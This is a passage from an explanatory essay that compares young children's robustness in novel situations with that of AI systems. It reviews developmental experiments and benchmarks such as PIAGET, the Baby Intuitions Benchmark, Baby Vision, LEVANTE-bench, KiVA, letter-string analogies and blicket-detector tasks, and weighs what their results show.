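A child can also reach a goal without understanding the situation. *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment, first published in 2024, with 100 children aged seven to ten. They are older than the young children in the argument, but their task is a good example of a situation in which earlier instruction is wrong.

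Each child had five minutes to open five locked boxes with 13 keys. A teacher in a video had told them that a key opens the box of the same colour and had demonstrated this with the red box, the only one for which the rule worked. The number on the right key matched the number of shapes on the box, and a child had to pick the box up to count them all. Even the right key did not always work on the first try.

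Of the 100 children, 66 opened all five boxes. Afterwards, they chose keys for pictures of boxes they had not seen, and only 15% applied the true rule. Most of the others seemed to follow an incorrect rule. Thirty children had never examined a box, so they had little chance of discovering that the number of shapes mattered.

Children could open the boxes without learning the rule. With five boxes and 13 keys there are only 65 pairs to try, and a child who finds the right key for one box can move on to the next. But Qin and colleagues found that random trial and error did not fit the children's behaviour. Their best model assumed that children sometimes blamed the lock when a key failed, and that they could make up a separate explanation for each box. Both are reasonable responses to unreliable keys, but a child who explains each box separately can open them without finding a rule that would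 work on new ones.

Whether the children were robust therefore depends on the goal. Two-thirds of them achieved what the experimenter had asked despite false instructions, which is a fairly good result for completing the task but a poor one for transferring what they had learned to a new case. Four-year-olds might not do even worse, since younger children are sometimes more willing to consider an unusual cause, but the experiment gives no reason to expect them to do well.

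### Adults who foresee the dangers

In all these experiments, an adult had made sure that mistakes were harmless, as adults do in much of a young child's life. They put gates across stairs, lock away medicines and hold a child's hand near traffic. Parents thus anticipate dangers that the child does not, which is also part of an engineer's work.

In experiments Karen Adolph published in 1997, infants who had learned to avoid steep slopes when crawling would set off down the same slopes once they had begun to walk, and an experimenter had to catch them. The slopes were familiar but walking was new, and what the infants had learned as crawlers did not carry over.

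Injuries remain common even with adult protection. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, drowning kills more American children aged one to four than anything else. Water attracts toddlers, who don't understand the danger and can't get themselves out. In a broader estimate from 2008, the World Health Organization and UNICEF estimated that unintentional injuries killed about 830,000 people under 18 each year. That figure includes teenagers and partly reflects poverty and dangerous roads, so it doesn't measure how well young children handle new situations.

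Children also seek help when they can get it. *It's not who you know* (Rawlings, Flynn and Kendal, 2026) cites an experiment in which three- to five-year-olds could either try an unfamiliar puzzle box at once or watch an adult first, and three-quarters chose to watch. Watching first is sensible, and arguably part of a child's robustness, but it works only if somebody nearby knows what to do, just as MYCIN depended on a physician with common sense.

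### What "as robust as a young child" can mean

A claim that a machine is or isn't as robust as a young child has to specify the child's age, the ability being tested and the amount of adult help. On the hook task, unaided four-year-olds succeed about 7% of the time, but those who have just watched an adult bend a hook succeed almost every time, so a machine could do better than the first group and still do worse than the second.

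The third premise is well supported for expectations about how solid objects behave, for inferring simple causes from a few examples, and for learning from a demonstration. It is false for four-year-olds inventing a hook, for three-year-olds predicting where someone with a mistaken belief will search, and for young children facing physical danger alone. The snowman example draws on one of children's strengths, knowing what sort of thing an object is and how it is likely to move. But a three-year-old could not drive the car, so the example compares the machine with a combination of a child's knowledge of snowmen and an adult's ability to act on it.

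### Conditions of a fair comparison

Children and machines must both understand what the experimenter wants. When an adult spreads out one of two equal rows of counters and asks again whether they have the same number, many children aged four to six say that the longer row has more. James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson showed in 1974 that more of them answer correctly if a "naughty" teddy bear disturbs the row by accident. When an adult changes the row deliberately and repeats the question, children may think the answer should change too. Tests of machines need similar care. Dhole turned tasks with dolls and blicket detectors into written questions, and acknowledges that some of them would arguably be better with pictures or objects, as in the original experiments.

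A test's answer format should not hide an ability or make one appear where there is none. A young child who can't yet explain an answer may be able to show it by pointing or looking. Dhole notes that children are also better at inferring that A is longer than C, given that A is longer than B and B is longer than C, when the task puts less strain on memory. If a test is meant to measure reasoning, researchers should allow machines similar aids. But an easier format can also reward a system for giving the same answer every time. For example, a system that calls every scene impossible will detect every vanished object. Moore and colleagues therefore include scenes in which almost nothing happens, to measure how often a system gives each answer by default. Their tests also change one feature at a time, such as whether the object is new or passes behind a screen, so that researchers can trace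 a failure to its cause.

Prior experience is the hardest condition to equalize, and it matters even in comparisons between children and birds. The University of Birmingham describes experiments that gave children aged four to seven a chance to use a ready-made hook first, as crows in earlier studies had done. The children then became much more likely to make one themselves and did at least as well as the crows. But familiarity with a material is not enough. Rawlings describes children in the Republic of Congo who had two weeks to play with pipe cleaners. They made necklaces and bracelets, but few made a hook when tested.

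Infants tested in a laboratory have months of experience of the world but have never seen the experiment. To approximate this, Moore and colleagues let developers train their systems on ordinary scenes from a simulated room but withheld the impossible scenes and some of the objects and movements used in the test. Language models, by contrast, may have been trained on descriptions of the test itself. Dhole points out that books and websites discuss the false-belief task at length, so a story that is new to a four-year-old may closely resemble a model's training text.

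Children and AI systems also differ in how much experience they have had. A four-year-old who has been awake for 12 hours a day has had about 17,500 hours, whereas a person would need centuries to read the text used to train a large language model. This difference matters a great deal when comparing how efficiently they learn. A test of robustness is still possible, because a system trained on any amount of data can meet something new, provided the experimenter has ruled out that the test material was in the training data.

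## Tests of seeing and of everyday expectations about objects and people

Gunning's proposal to hold machines to the standard of infants became a DARPA programme called Machine Common Sense, which began funding research teams in 2019. Engineers and developmental psychologists worked together to build AI systems that would match babies' knowledge of objects, people and places, while separate teams tested the systems.

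### Recognizing impossible events

Moore and colleagues belonged to one of the testing teams and called their set of tests PIAGET. By 2022 it included eight tasks in which a system watches short animated scenes and signals whether each is plausible. The evaluators expected to have about 40 tasks by the end of the programme in 2024.

One task tests whether a system expects an object to follow a continuous path. In the possible version, an object slides across a room or flies through it in an arc. In the impossible version, it vanishes partway and reappears a moment later at the point it would have reached by then. In some scenes, the object goes behind one screen and comes out from behind a second, but in the impossible version it never appears in the gap between them.

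The scenes vary in the object's movement (three kinds), whether the event is possible, whether there are screens, and whether the system could have trained on that object, giving 24 kinds of scene (3 × 2 × 2 × 2). The evaluators made 50 sets of scenes with different wall colours and floor textures so that these details could not determine the result.

Including objects the systems had not seen in training makes this a test of novelty as well as of a basic expectation, and some systems generalized to these objects better than others. On average, the systems judged possible scenes more accurately when no screens hid the object, and they handled straight movements better than arcs. Every system was more likely to call a possible scene impossible than to make the opposite mistake, a bias the evaluators had found in all their tests of objects so far. A robot with this bias would keep raising false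 alarms about ordinary events. The comparison with infants is indirect because the standard comes from earlier experiments, in which infants watched different scenes.

In a later talk reviewing the programme, *What Developmental Science brings to the creation of Artificial General Intelligence*, Moore stressed the value of psychologists' experimental methods for testing AI. According to the notes to Human Centered's interview with him, *Can AI Take Common Sense from a Baby?* (2025), tools built on large language models lack a baby's ability to generalize to novel situations without words or additional training. That is close to the conclusion of the argument about children. But PIAGET's published results from 2022 concern systems that the programme's own teams built, so they are not direct evidence about the language models of 2025. DARPA (2022) also reported some progress in the programme,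 describing robots that performed better in experiments after training only in simulation.

### Goals and efficient movement

The programme also helped pay for a direct comparison. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues gave 11-month-olds and neural networks the same six tasks, known as the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. The tasks use animations, seen from above, of simple shapes without eyes or limbs moving around a grid. The infants watched at home over Zoom while their parents kept their eyes closed.

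Each task begins with eight videos of a shape behaving consistently, for example by always going to the same one of two objects. In this example, the objects then swap places for two test videos. The shape goes to its usual object in the new place in one video, and to the other object in the old place in the second. The second ending looks more like the earlier videos, but it is the unexpected one if the shape wanted that particular object. An infant who noticed only where the shape went would therefore look longer at the first ending.

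The main experiment included 288 sessions with 58 infants, 32 of whom completed all six tasks. In the table, *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the ending had no effect on how long infants looked. Researchers usually call a result reliable if *p* is below 0.05.

| Task | Unexpected ending | Did infants look longer at it? | Was it harder for the models to predict? |
|---|---|---|---|
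| Goal-directed | The shape goes to the other object after the two swap places | Yes (*p* = 0.049) | No; one model did worse on the expected ending |
| Multi-agent | The original shape, not a newcomer, goes to the other object | No (*p* = 0.071, in the opposite direction) | No |
| Inaccessible goal | The shape goes to the other object although it can still reach the first | No (*p* = 0.891) | Yes, for one model |
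| Efficient agent | A shape that took efficient paths makes a needless detour | Yes (*p* = 0.008) | Yes |
| Inefficient agent | A shape that always made detours makes another | Not reliably (*p* = 0.119) | No |
| Instrumental action | The shape fetches a key that it no longer needs | No (*p* = 0.853) | Yes, but only when the barrier had gone |

The infants responded reliably in two of the six tasks, and a smaller experiment with 26 infants had already found the same two effects. Across all six tasks, they did not look reliably longer at the unexpected endings (*p* = 0.133). The experiment's design may explain some of the failures. The newcomer in the multi-agent task appeared only in the expected ending and may have attracted attention by being new. The infants also had no experience with the key.

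Stojnić and colleagues also conclude that infants expect efficient movement from a shape that has always moved inefficiently. They base this on the infants' responses, which did not differ reliably between the two efficiency tasks (*p* = 0.484). This is weak support, because an experiment can fail to detect a real difference.

The three models learned from thousands of animations set in the same grid world, all with expected endings. Two predicted the shape's next move and the third predicted the next frame of the video. For each ending, the researchers took the model's largest prediction error as a measure of surprise. Elements such as barriers, keys and a shape that preferred one object to another appeared separately in the training videos, but the models had to combine them in the tests.

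The models predicted new examples of the training tasks well. The first two had an average error of about 0.8% of the maximum, although one was much worse at learning which object a shape preferred. On the tests, none of the three treated the shape's goal as an object. One treated it as a location, and the other two formed no expectation. The benchmark therefore measures a response to novelty, and these models failed tests that the infants passed.

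To compare the overall patterns, the researchers put each model's surprise and the infants' looking times on a common scale, *z*, and calculated

difference = √[(1/6) × Σ(z_model − z_infants)²]

with the sum running over the unexpected endings of the six tasks. The models scored 0.297, 0.319 and 0.492. An imaginary model that showed no surprise at anything scored 0.143, so it resembled the infants more closely than any of the real ones. That looks damning for the models, but it is partly because the infants showed little preference in most of the tasks.

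The key task shows why the details of a test matter. The models seemed to do better than infants at recognizing a needless trip to the key. But their success disappeared when the barrier was still on the screen but no longer in the way, so they had not learned what the key was for. *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*, the abstract of an invited NeurIPS talk, suggests that neglect of experimental methods like these may partly explain why AI systems beat people on many benchmarks but still struggle with real-world tasks.

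Other systems have done much better on the benchmark than the three models that failed in 2023. In 2022 Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reported near-perfect accuracy on most of its tasks with a program that treats each shape as a planner and infers its goals from its movements. Its designers built in the idea that agents have goals and pursue them efficiently. In 2024 Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues reported large gains on several tasks with a neural network that represents a scene as a set of related objects. Both successes still depended on designers who had chosen a suitable way to represent the scenes.

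### Learning physics from video

DeepMind's PLATO, which Luis Piloto and colleagues described in 2022, is an earlier example of the same approach applied to objects. Its training videos contained no impossible events, and every object in them was already outlined. The network compressed each object into a short code and learned to predict the codes in the next frame.

The researchers then tested PLATO with pairs of possible and impossible videos. In the impossible ones, objects vanished, jumped from place to place, passed through each other, changed their appearance or swerved for no reason. PLATO's prediction errors were larger for the impossible videos in all five cases, and 28 hours of training video were enough to produce such effects. Versions of the network that did not treat objects separately did much worse. PLATO also responded correctly to another laboratory's videos, with objects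 and events it had not trained on, so it had some ability to deal with novelty. But PLATO was given the outlines of the objects in a scene, whereas an infant has to find the objects unaided.

Meta's V-JEPA did not need those outlines. Quentin Garrido and colleagues reported in 2025 that it had learned some of the same expectations from ordinary videos. During training, V-JEPA sees a video with parts hidden and predicts those parts. It doesn't predict every pixel. Instead, it predicts a compressed description, which can leave out details such as the exact pattern of leaves on a tree. In the tests, the researchers measured

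surprise = average distance between predicted and actual descriptions

and counted an answer as correct if the impossible video in a matched pair produced the greater surprise. Guessing would score 50%. V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, without any training on that test. On a set of filmed scenes based on infant experiments, it scored 62%. Even a version that had trained on about a week of unique video did better than chance.

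This does test distribution shift, since ordinary videos contain few objects that vanish. But choosing between two videos is easier than judging one. A system biased towards calling everything impossible, as Moore and colleagues found, could still put every pair in the right order. A robot encounters events one at a time, with no matching impossible version for comparison.

In June 2025 Meta researchers released IntPhys 2, a harder test with more complex and realistic scenes. It checks whether models expect objects to persist, keep their properties, move continuously and stay solid. Most models scored about 50%, the score expected from guessing, while people were almost always right. V-JEPA's 98% on the older test is therefore weak evidence that video models of that time could cope with more complex scenes. Newer models may do better, and the people in this comparison were adults, not young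 children.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, had similar trouble at the time. In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2025) tested several on intuitive physics, causal reasoning and understanding other people's preferences, and found that they fell short of human adults. The tests drew on experiments from cognitive science, so they measured basic understanding more than the ability to cope with a new kind of situation.

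### Recognizing objects in distorted pictures

A system that cannot recognize an object has little chance to apply any knowledge of how objects behave. Lukas Huber, Robert Geirhos and Felix Wichmann tested recognition in a 2023 study. They briefly showed pictures of familiar things to 146 children aged 4 to 15, and to adults and neural networks. Some of the pictures were distorted, for example by random black and white dots. Few four-year-olds have practised recognizing a bear through such dots, so the distorted pictures are a good test of their robustness, even though bears are familiar to them.

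Children aged four to six recognized distorted pictures better than networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. Networks trained on far larger collections were as robust as people. But the children needed relatively little experience to become so robust, according to the researchers' estimates of how many images a child has seen.

When a picture combined the outline of one thing with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, children and adults mostly identified it by the outline, while the networks relied more on texture. Texture is often a useful shortcut in photographs, but it is easily lost when dots cover the picture.

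A 2025 study by Vladislav Ayzenberg and colleagues extended the result to three-year-olds, who could identify objects from sparse or disrupted drawings shown for only a tenth of a second. A range of computer models matched them only after training on more examples of objects than a child could have experienced.

These studies support the third premise for one specific ability, since young children recognize familiar objects under unfamiliar conditions. By 2023 some machines could do so too, so the studies do not support the claim that machines can't. Children and machines still differ greatly in how much data they need. The very large collections of web images used to train networks may also include many blurred, noisy and damaged pictures, so a distortion that is new to a child may already be in a network's training data.

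### Mazes, tangled lines and hidden blocks

More recent tests of seeing require more than naming an object. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) presents 388 questions about pictures, divided into 22 types. The tasks include following a line through a tangle, finding two identical figures and counting the blocks in a stack that hides some of them. To choose the types, the researchers consulted textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. They then searched the Web for similar pictures and discarded any that required much reading or cultural knowledge.

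Sixteen adults with university degrees answered all 388 questions and averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, averaged 49.7% over three runs, and GPT-5.2 came second with 34.4%. The size of the gap depended greatly on the type of question:

| Type of question | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the rule in a series of patterns | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
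| Choose the view of a solid from another side | 93.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Find a way through a maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Count blocks in a stack | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Find identical figures | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Connect the ends of tangled lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |

Chen and colleagues think the models lose visual information by turning pictures into words before reasoning about them. "A red car on a road" describes a scene well enough for many purposes, but no such phrase describes the exact curve of an edge. In one of their examples, lines lead from three pieces of rubbish to three coloured bins. Gemini described each line's route in words, switched lines at a crossing and matched two items to the wrong bins.

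Some of the evidence fits this explanation. When the researchers trained a small model on 1,400 similar questions, rewarding correct answers, its overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, while its score on questions about following lines and paths fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. One might expect this if the training mostly improves reasoning in words. But avoiding words was not enough for models that answer by drawing on the picture. The best of these got 18.3% of an adapted set of questions right, and none solved a single maze.

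The comparison with children is much smaller than the one with adults. Eighty children from a single school population, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, answered only 20 of the questions during a 45-minute class period. Most models scored below the average three-year-old on these questions. Gemini scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds, a difference of about four answers.

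Chen and colleagues' own results contradict their statement that even three-year-olds can solve such tasks effortlessly, at least as a general claim. If Gemini beat the three-year-olds and still scored 20 points below the six-year-olds, the three-year-olds must have been more than 20 points behind the six-year-olds.

The test measures basic visual skills, not how a child or machine copes with a situation nobody anticipated. Mazes and hidden blocks are common in children's puzzle books, even if each picture is new. A low score still matters for robustness, because a car or robot that loses track of a line at a crossing may misperceive the scene and act wrongly, even if its decision would be sensible for the scene it perceived.

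### Higher scores since January 2026

By mid-2026, websites that collect benchmark scores listed much higher results, with 76.3% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and 95.4% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which could write and run Python code during the test. These second-hand figures are less certain than the January results, for which Chen and colleagues published their full method.

The score with Python measures something different from the January scores. With Python, a model can enlarge part of a picture, compare two figures pixel by pixel, or turn a maze into a grid and run a short program to search for a route. This is a legitimate way to solve the problem, and Chen and colleagues note that people also use aids, such as tracing a route with a finger or drawing on the picture. But a program that finds the route does not show that the model could follow it by eye, so the difference between 49.7% without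 code and 95.4% with it should not be taken as a measure of better seeing.

If the 76.3% figure is accurate and comes from a run without such tools, it would be a more direct sign of improvement. The best score would have risen by more than 26 points within months, which would be strong evidence that January's failures were not a fixed limit of vision-language models. Muse Spark would still have answered 23.7% of the questions wrong, about four times the adults' error rate of 5.9%.

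Neither score can show that a model now sees as well as a six-year-old, because no children answered the full set. Developers can also train on close copies of public questions, deliberately or not. The pictures came from the Web, and the researchers' experiment shows how easily a developer could collect more of the same kind. Several of the researchers work at Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi. That does not mean the company trained its model on the test, but it is another reason to want an independent check with new, unpublished questions, which children aged three and six should also answer.

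The January claim that leading models do worse than young children at basic visual tasks was well supported for most of the models tested then. Without a new comparison, it is no longer safe to assume that the claim holds for current leading models.

### Six tasks for children aged five to twelve

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, June 2026) makes some of these comparisons with a larger set of data, the answers of 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Germany and Canada. Most of that age range is past early childhood, so only the results for the youngest children bear on the argument about young children. The researchers gave the same six kinds of question to 19 models that anyone can download and to three commercial ones: GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

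| Task | What the child does | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Matches a word to one of four pictures | Relatively well |
| Sentence understanding | Matches a sentence to one of four pictures | Relatively well |
| Mathematics | Identifies and compares numbers, does arithmetic and fractions | Relatively well; two commercial models made no errors on the questions in one analysis |
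| Theory of mind | Answers questions about the beliefs and feelings of people in a story | Better in larger models, with similar results for each kind of question |
| Matrix reasoning | Chooses the missing picture in a three-by-three pattern | Poorly, including the commercial models |
| Mental rotation | Decides which of two shapes is a rotated copy and which is a mirror image | At about the 50% expected from guessing |

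The children did not all answer the same questions, because the test chose harder or easier ones to suit each child. A simple average would therefore be misleading. Instead, the researchers estimated each child's ability, θ, and each question's difficulty, δ, using models whose basic form is

chance of a correct answer = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

A child whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. If the child's ability is one unit higher, the chance rises to about 73%. The researchers also allowed for lucky guesses. With these estimates, the researchers could calculate how the children would have done on questions they never saw.

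Children and models had difficulty with different questions. In mathematics, fractions and multiplication were hard for children, while the models had most trouble counting objects in a picture. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones, but the models did better with solid shapes.

Tan and colleagues also compared the wrong answers. If *d* is the share of children who choose an option and *m* is the share of the model's attempts in which it chooses that option, the mismatch on a question is

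mismatch = Σ d × log(d / m)

with the sum running over all the options. It is zero when the shares match exactly. In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, small models made mistakes more like those of children with lower scores, who were often younger, and larger models matched the more able children better. There was no such pattern for vocabulary or matrix reasoning. It would therefore be misleading to say that a model has reached the level of a child of a certain age, even if its score on one task is the same.

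The test conditions may have contributed to the models' failure on mental rotation. The researchers reduced every picture to 512 by 512 pixels and limited the commercial models to 2,048 tokens, or short pieces of text, per response, so a model that reasons at length could run out of tokens. In separate trials with smaller models, however, no change of instructions reliably raised performance above chance. Some versions seemed to reach 59%, but that was because they favoured answers in a certain position. Tan and colleagues mention that specialized vision networks can do mental rotation very well, so the weakness of these vision-language models does not extend to machines in general.

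Most of the six tasks measure knowledge and basic skills. A child who picks the right picture for "carrot" learned the word before the test, and so did a model that picks it. The questions are also public, so some newer models may have trained on them. Matrix reasoning comes closest to testing novelty, because the child or model has to work out each pattern's rule before applying it to the missing picture, though practice with similar puzzles can help even there.

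## Tests of applying a rule to new material and working out unfamiliar things

In a matrix puzzle, the missing picture is made of the same kinds of shapes as the pictures that reveal the rule. Other experiments keep the rule but change the material, to test whether a child or a model can still apply it. For example, someone who understands what "the next letter" means should be able to find the next letter in an unfamiliar alphabet if they are given its order. In harder experiments, the child or model has to discover how something works by trying it.

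### Letter puzzles in an invented alphabet

If "a b" changes to "a c", what does "g h" change to? Most people answer "g i", because the last letter has moved one place along the alphabet. In *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) gave puzzles like this to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models. There were five puzzles in ordinary letters, five in Greek letters and five in an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols, with the same rules each time. One puzzle looked like this:

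| Alphabet | Example | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | a b changes to a c | g h | g i |
| Greek | α β changes to α γ | ζ η | ζ θ |
| Invented | `* @` changes to `* %` | `~ $` | `~ {` |

The invented alphabet begins `* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ {`. The example replaces the second symbol, `@`, with the next one in the list, `%`, and the same rule changes `$` to `{`. The researchers showed everyone the list, so nobody had to know the order beforehand.

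The table gives the share of puzzles that each group solved.

| | Latin | Greek | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children aged 7–9 | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The children did as well with unfamiliar symbols as with ordinary letters, while every model got worse. GPT-4o and Llama easily beat the children in the Latin alphabet, and Llama still beat the children in Greek, but all four models did worse than the children in an invented alphabet. Testing only the Latin alphabet would have suggested that GPT-4o and Llama were better than the children at this kind of reasoning.

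Some of the models had trouble with the unfamiliar alphabet itself. Llama, for example, did poorly when Stevenson and colleagues asked which symbol came before or after another in the invented alphabet. Claude 3.5 answered such questions well in all three alphabets, but it often failed to use that ability inside a puzzle and did much worse on the invented puzzles than on the Latin ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), by Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, describes a similar gap in older GPT models. These models could generally name the next or previous letter in each altered alphabet, but unlike adults, they had great difficulty with the puzzles in symbols.

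One scoring decision lowered the models' scores. A solver could read the first example as "replace the last letter with c" and answer "g c". The researchers acknowledge that this answer is defensible but marked it wrong because people don't give it. Such literal answers made up 13% of GPT-4o's responses. If they counted as correct, its score over all 15 puzzles would rise from 65% to 78%, compared with 66% for the children.

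The models also had to answer in at most ten tokens, which left no room to work through the list step by step. Stevenson and colleagues mention that GPT-4 could solve puzzles in altered alphabets by writing and running a program that numbered the letters. They rightly regard this as very different from what children do, but a system that reached the right answer by counting would still have coped with the new alphabet.

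Letter-string puzzles date from a 1980s research project, so the models' developers could have known the format, and the training text probably included examples. The order of the invented symbols was new to the models. The result is good evidence that four 2024 models, answering immediately, transferred a simple rule less well than schoolchildren did. It can't be extended to the reasoning models of 2026, which work differently. The children tested were also older than the young children in the argument.

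### Changing toys and household objects

*KiVA* tests the same ability with pictures of toys and household objects, so children too young to read can take it. Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues (2024) gave it to 42 children aged three to five, 250 adults and four vision-language models. Each problem begins with an object that changes in size, colour, number or orientation, or into its mirror image. For example, one toy might become two. The child then sees a different object and three possible changes to it, and has to pick the one that matches the first change.

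Before this step, the researchers asked what had changed and, if the answer was right, how it had changed. These questions help distinguish children who failed the last step because they didn't notice the change from those who noticed it but couldn't apply it to the new object. Guessing would score 25% on the first question, and 33% on the second question and on the final choice.

The models were good at the first step, naming the kind of change, and three of them beat the children at recognizing changes of colour and rotation. They were worse at the second step, describing the change exactly, and worse still at the third, choosing the matching outcome for a new object. The best model, a December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1, handled colour and size fairly well but did worse than the children with number and mirror images. Two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS, did no better than chance.

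Even when the models were told the correct rule, they still often failed to choose the right outcome in a sample of problems about number, rotation and reflection. These failures are more informative than a low total score because they can't be explained by not having found the rule. Having the models write code, check their own answers or study two solved examples did not help.

None of the ten children who tried a harder version of the test did better than chance, whereas adults were nearly perfect. In this version, the new object began with a different size, colour, number or orientation from the one in the example, and the changes were more varied. Another 20 children took the easier version without being asked what had changed, and chose the right outcome less often than those who were asked. The questions apparently directed children's attention to the change. A three-year-old can therefore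 apply a simple rule to a new toy, but does better with an adult's guidance and may fail when the toy starts out looking different from the example.

Yiu and colleagues made the pictures from public collections of scanned objects, so the exact problems were new to the developers, although the changes they showed were ordinary, such as an object getting bigger. The problems are now public, along with a program that makes more of them. This does not affect the comparison for the models tested, but a high score by a later model would be harder to interpret. Evidence from other visual tests of current models is mixed. Reported scores on Baby Vision rose steeply during 2026, but the models that Tan and colleagues tested in June still did no better than guessing on mental rotation.

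### Drawing a circle with a teapot

Applying a rule is easier when an example supplies it, but in a tool problem the solver has to work out which property of an object matters. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) asked how someone could draw a circle without a compass, given a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom and a stove. The ruler is the object people associate with a compass, but only the teapot can replace the compass, because its base can be traced.

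The researchers put such problems to 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models. They also asked which object went best with the missing tool, and the right answer to that question is the ruler. Random guessing would score about 33% on either question.

| | Chose the associated object when asked what goes with the tool | Chose the useful object when asked to solve the problem |
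|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children aged 3–7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

The last model's score of 8.9% is the clearest sign of a shortcut. The score is far below chance, so the model was not just choosing at random. The association between words such as "ruler" and "compass" most likely drew it away from the useful object. Children identified the association at least as well as the models did, but mostly ignored it when the task was to draw a circle.

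Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough for discovering new tools. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, interpreted the same scores differently. They noted that GPT-4 scored 9.3 percentage points below the children, but the children scored 10.5 points below the adults, and nobody concluded from this that children can't find new uses for objects.

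Researchers wrote 20 new problems so that none could have appeared in a model's training data, and added a second tempting but useless object to each. In one problem, the solver has to sweep a floor without a broom and can choose a wig, a bucket, laundry detergent or an irrelevant object. GPT-3.5 never chose the wig, and the reason it gave was that a wig is not a cleaning tool. When told to assess each object in turn, GPT-4o chose the wig every time, giving the reason that the hair could work somewhat like bristles.

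With that instruction, GPT-4o scored 86.0% in the second of two experiments, compared with 88.2% for adults, a difference too small to be reliable. Without it, the model scored 81.3%. Adding five more wrong objects to the list as distractions lowered the scores to 71.0% for GPT-4o and 79.1% for adults.

Even with the instruction, GPT-4o failed one problem, which asked how to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife. The best choice was a ruler. GPT-4o chose a peeler because a ruler isn't sharp, whereas 80% of adults realized that a thin, hard edge will go through a cucumber. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that this is difficult to learn without handling such objects. A single problem can't establish that, but few people would bother to write down this sort of fact.

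The 2023 finding that language models choose unusual tools less well than young children may no longer hold. By 2025 GPT-4o had nearly matched adults on a harder set of problems, and adults had outscored children on the original set. But no children answered the new problems, so these scores don't prove that the model had overtaken them. Writing new problems keeps those exact questions out of the training data, but the data may still include some of the many published tips on improvising tools, perhaps including the use of a saucepan as a hammer.

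Both experiments also included the right answer among the options. Children choose well from such options, but most four- and five-year-olds fail to think of bending a pipe cleaner into a hook on their own. A model's score on a multiple-choice test is equally weak evidence that it could invent a tool without a suggestion.

### Working out which blocks start a machine

The blicket detector, a box that lights up when certain blocks are on it, is better suited to testing discovery because the blocks' appearance doesn't reveal what makes the box light up. Researchers have used it to compare children with language models and with learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to obtain a reward.

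The machine can follow a kind of rule that requires only one blicket or a kind that requires two or more together. Suppose the machine stays dark with block A alone and with block B alone, but lights up with A, B and C on it. If one blicket is enough, C must be the blicket. If two are required, A and B together might have lit the machine, and the obvious next step is to try them without C. A player who never considers the second kind of rule will see no reason to try that combination. Psychologists call a belief about which kinds of rule are possible an overhypothesis.

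In experiments that Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik describe, children played freely with a virtual version of the machine. Even four-year-olds worked out which blocks were blickets and used them to start the machine. *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) reports that children took an average of 12.45 actions when the machine needed a combination and 12.39 when one blicket was enough. The researchers had expected this because earlier work had found that children infer both kinds of rule equally well if they have enough evidence.

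The researchers then described the children's tests and their results in words to ChatGPT, PaLM and LaMDA, and asked which blocks were blickets. The models did not find the right kind of rule. Eliza Kosoy and her colleagues also designed a written test of whether a model can apply such a rule to another machine. In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022), the model reads about a striped machine that needs a combination of blocks and a dotted one that needs a single block. It then reads a few results from a checkerboard machine and has to say which of the first two machines the new one resembles. Only some versions of the test include examples that make it clear how the first two machines work.

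Two popular learning algorithms also did poorly, even though they had practised on every kind of rule before the test and the children had not. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik judged them extremely limited compared with the children, who needed only a handful of observations. This is strong evidence that the children learned faster than those algorithms, but weaker evidence about robustness, since a slow learner may still cope well once it has learned.

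The comparison with language models was uneven because the children chose their own tests. A child who suspects A and B can try them together, whereas a model reading a transcript sees only what another player happened to try. The task was also a poor test of handling something new, since some models named the researchers' own earlier articles on blicket detectors as the source of their answers. This makes a success hard to interpret, but it does not excuse the models' failures, which occurred despite their having read about the task.

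Newer studies let language models choose their own tests. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) examines confirmation bias, the tendency to look only for evidence that fits what one already believes. On each turn, a model can either put objects on the machine or guess the blickets and the rule. A player who thinks the red block is a blicket might keep testing combinations that include it, see the machine light up each time, and never find out that the blue block, also on the machine, was responsible. Models with a stronger confirmation bias tended to do worse, whether or not they reasoned at length before answering. Prompting models to consider the opposite of their current idea had much less effect on those that did not reason first.

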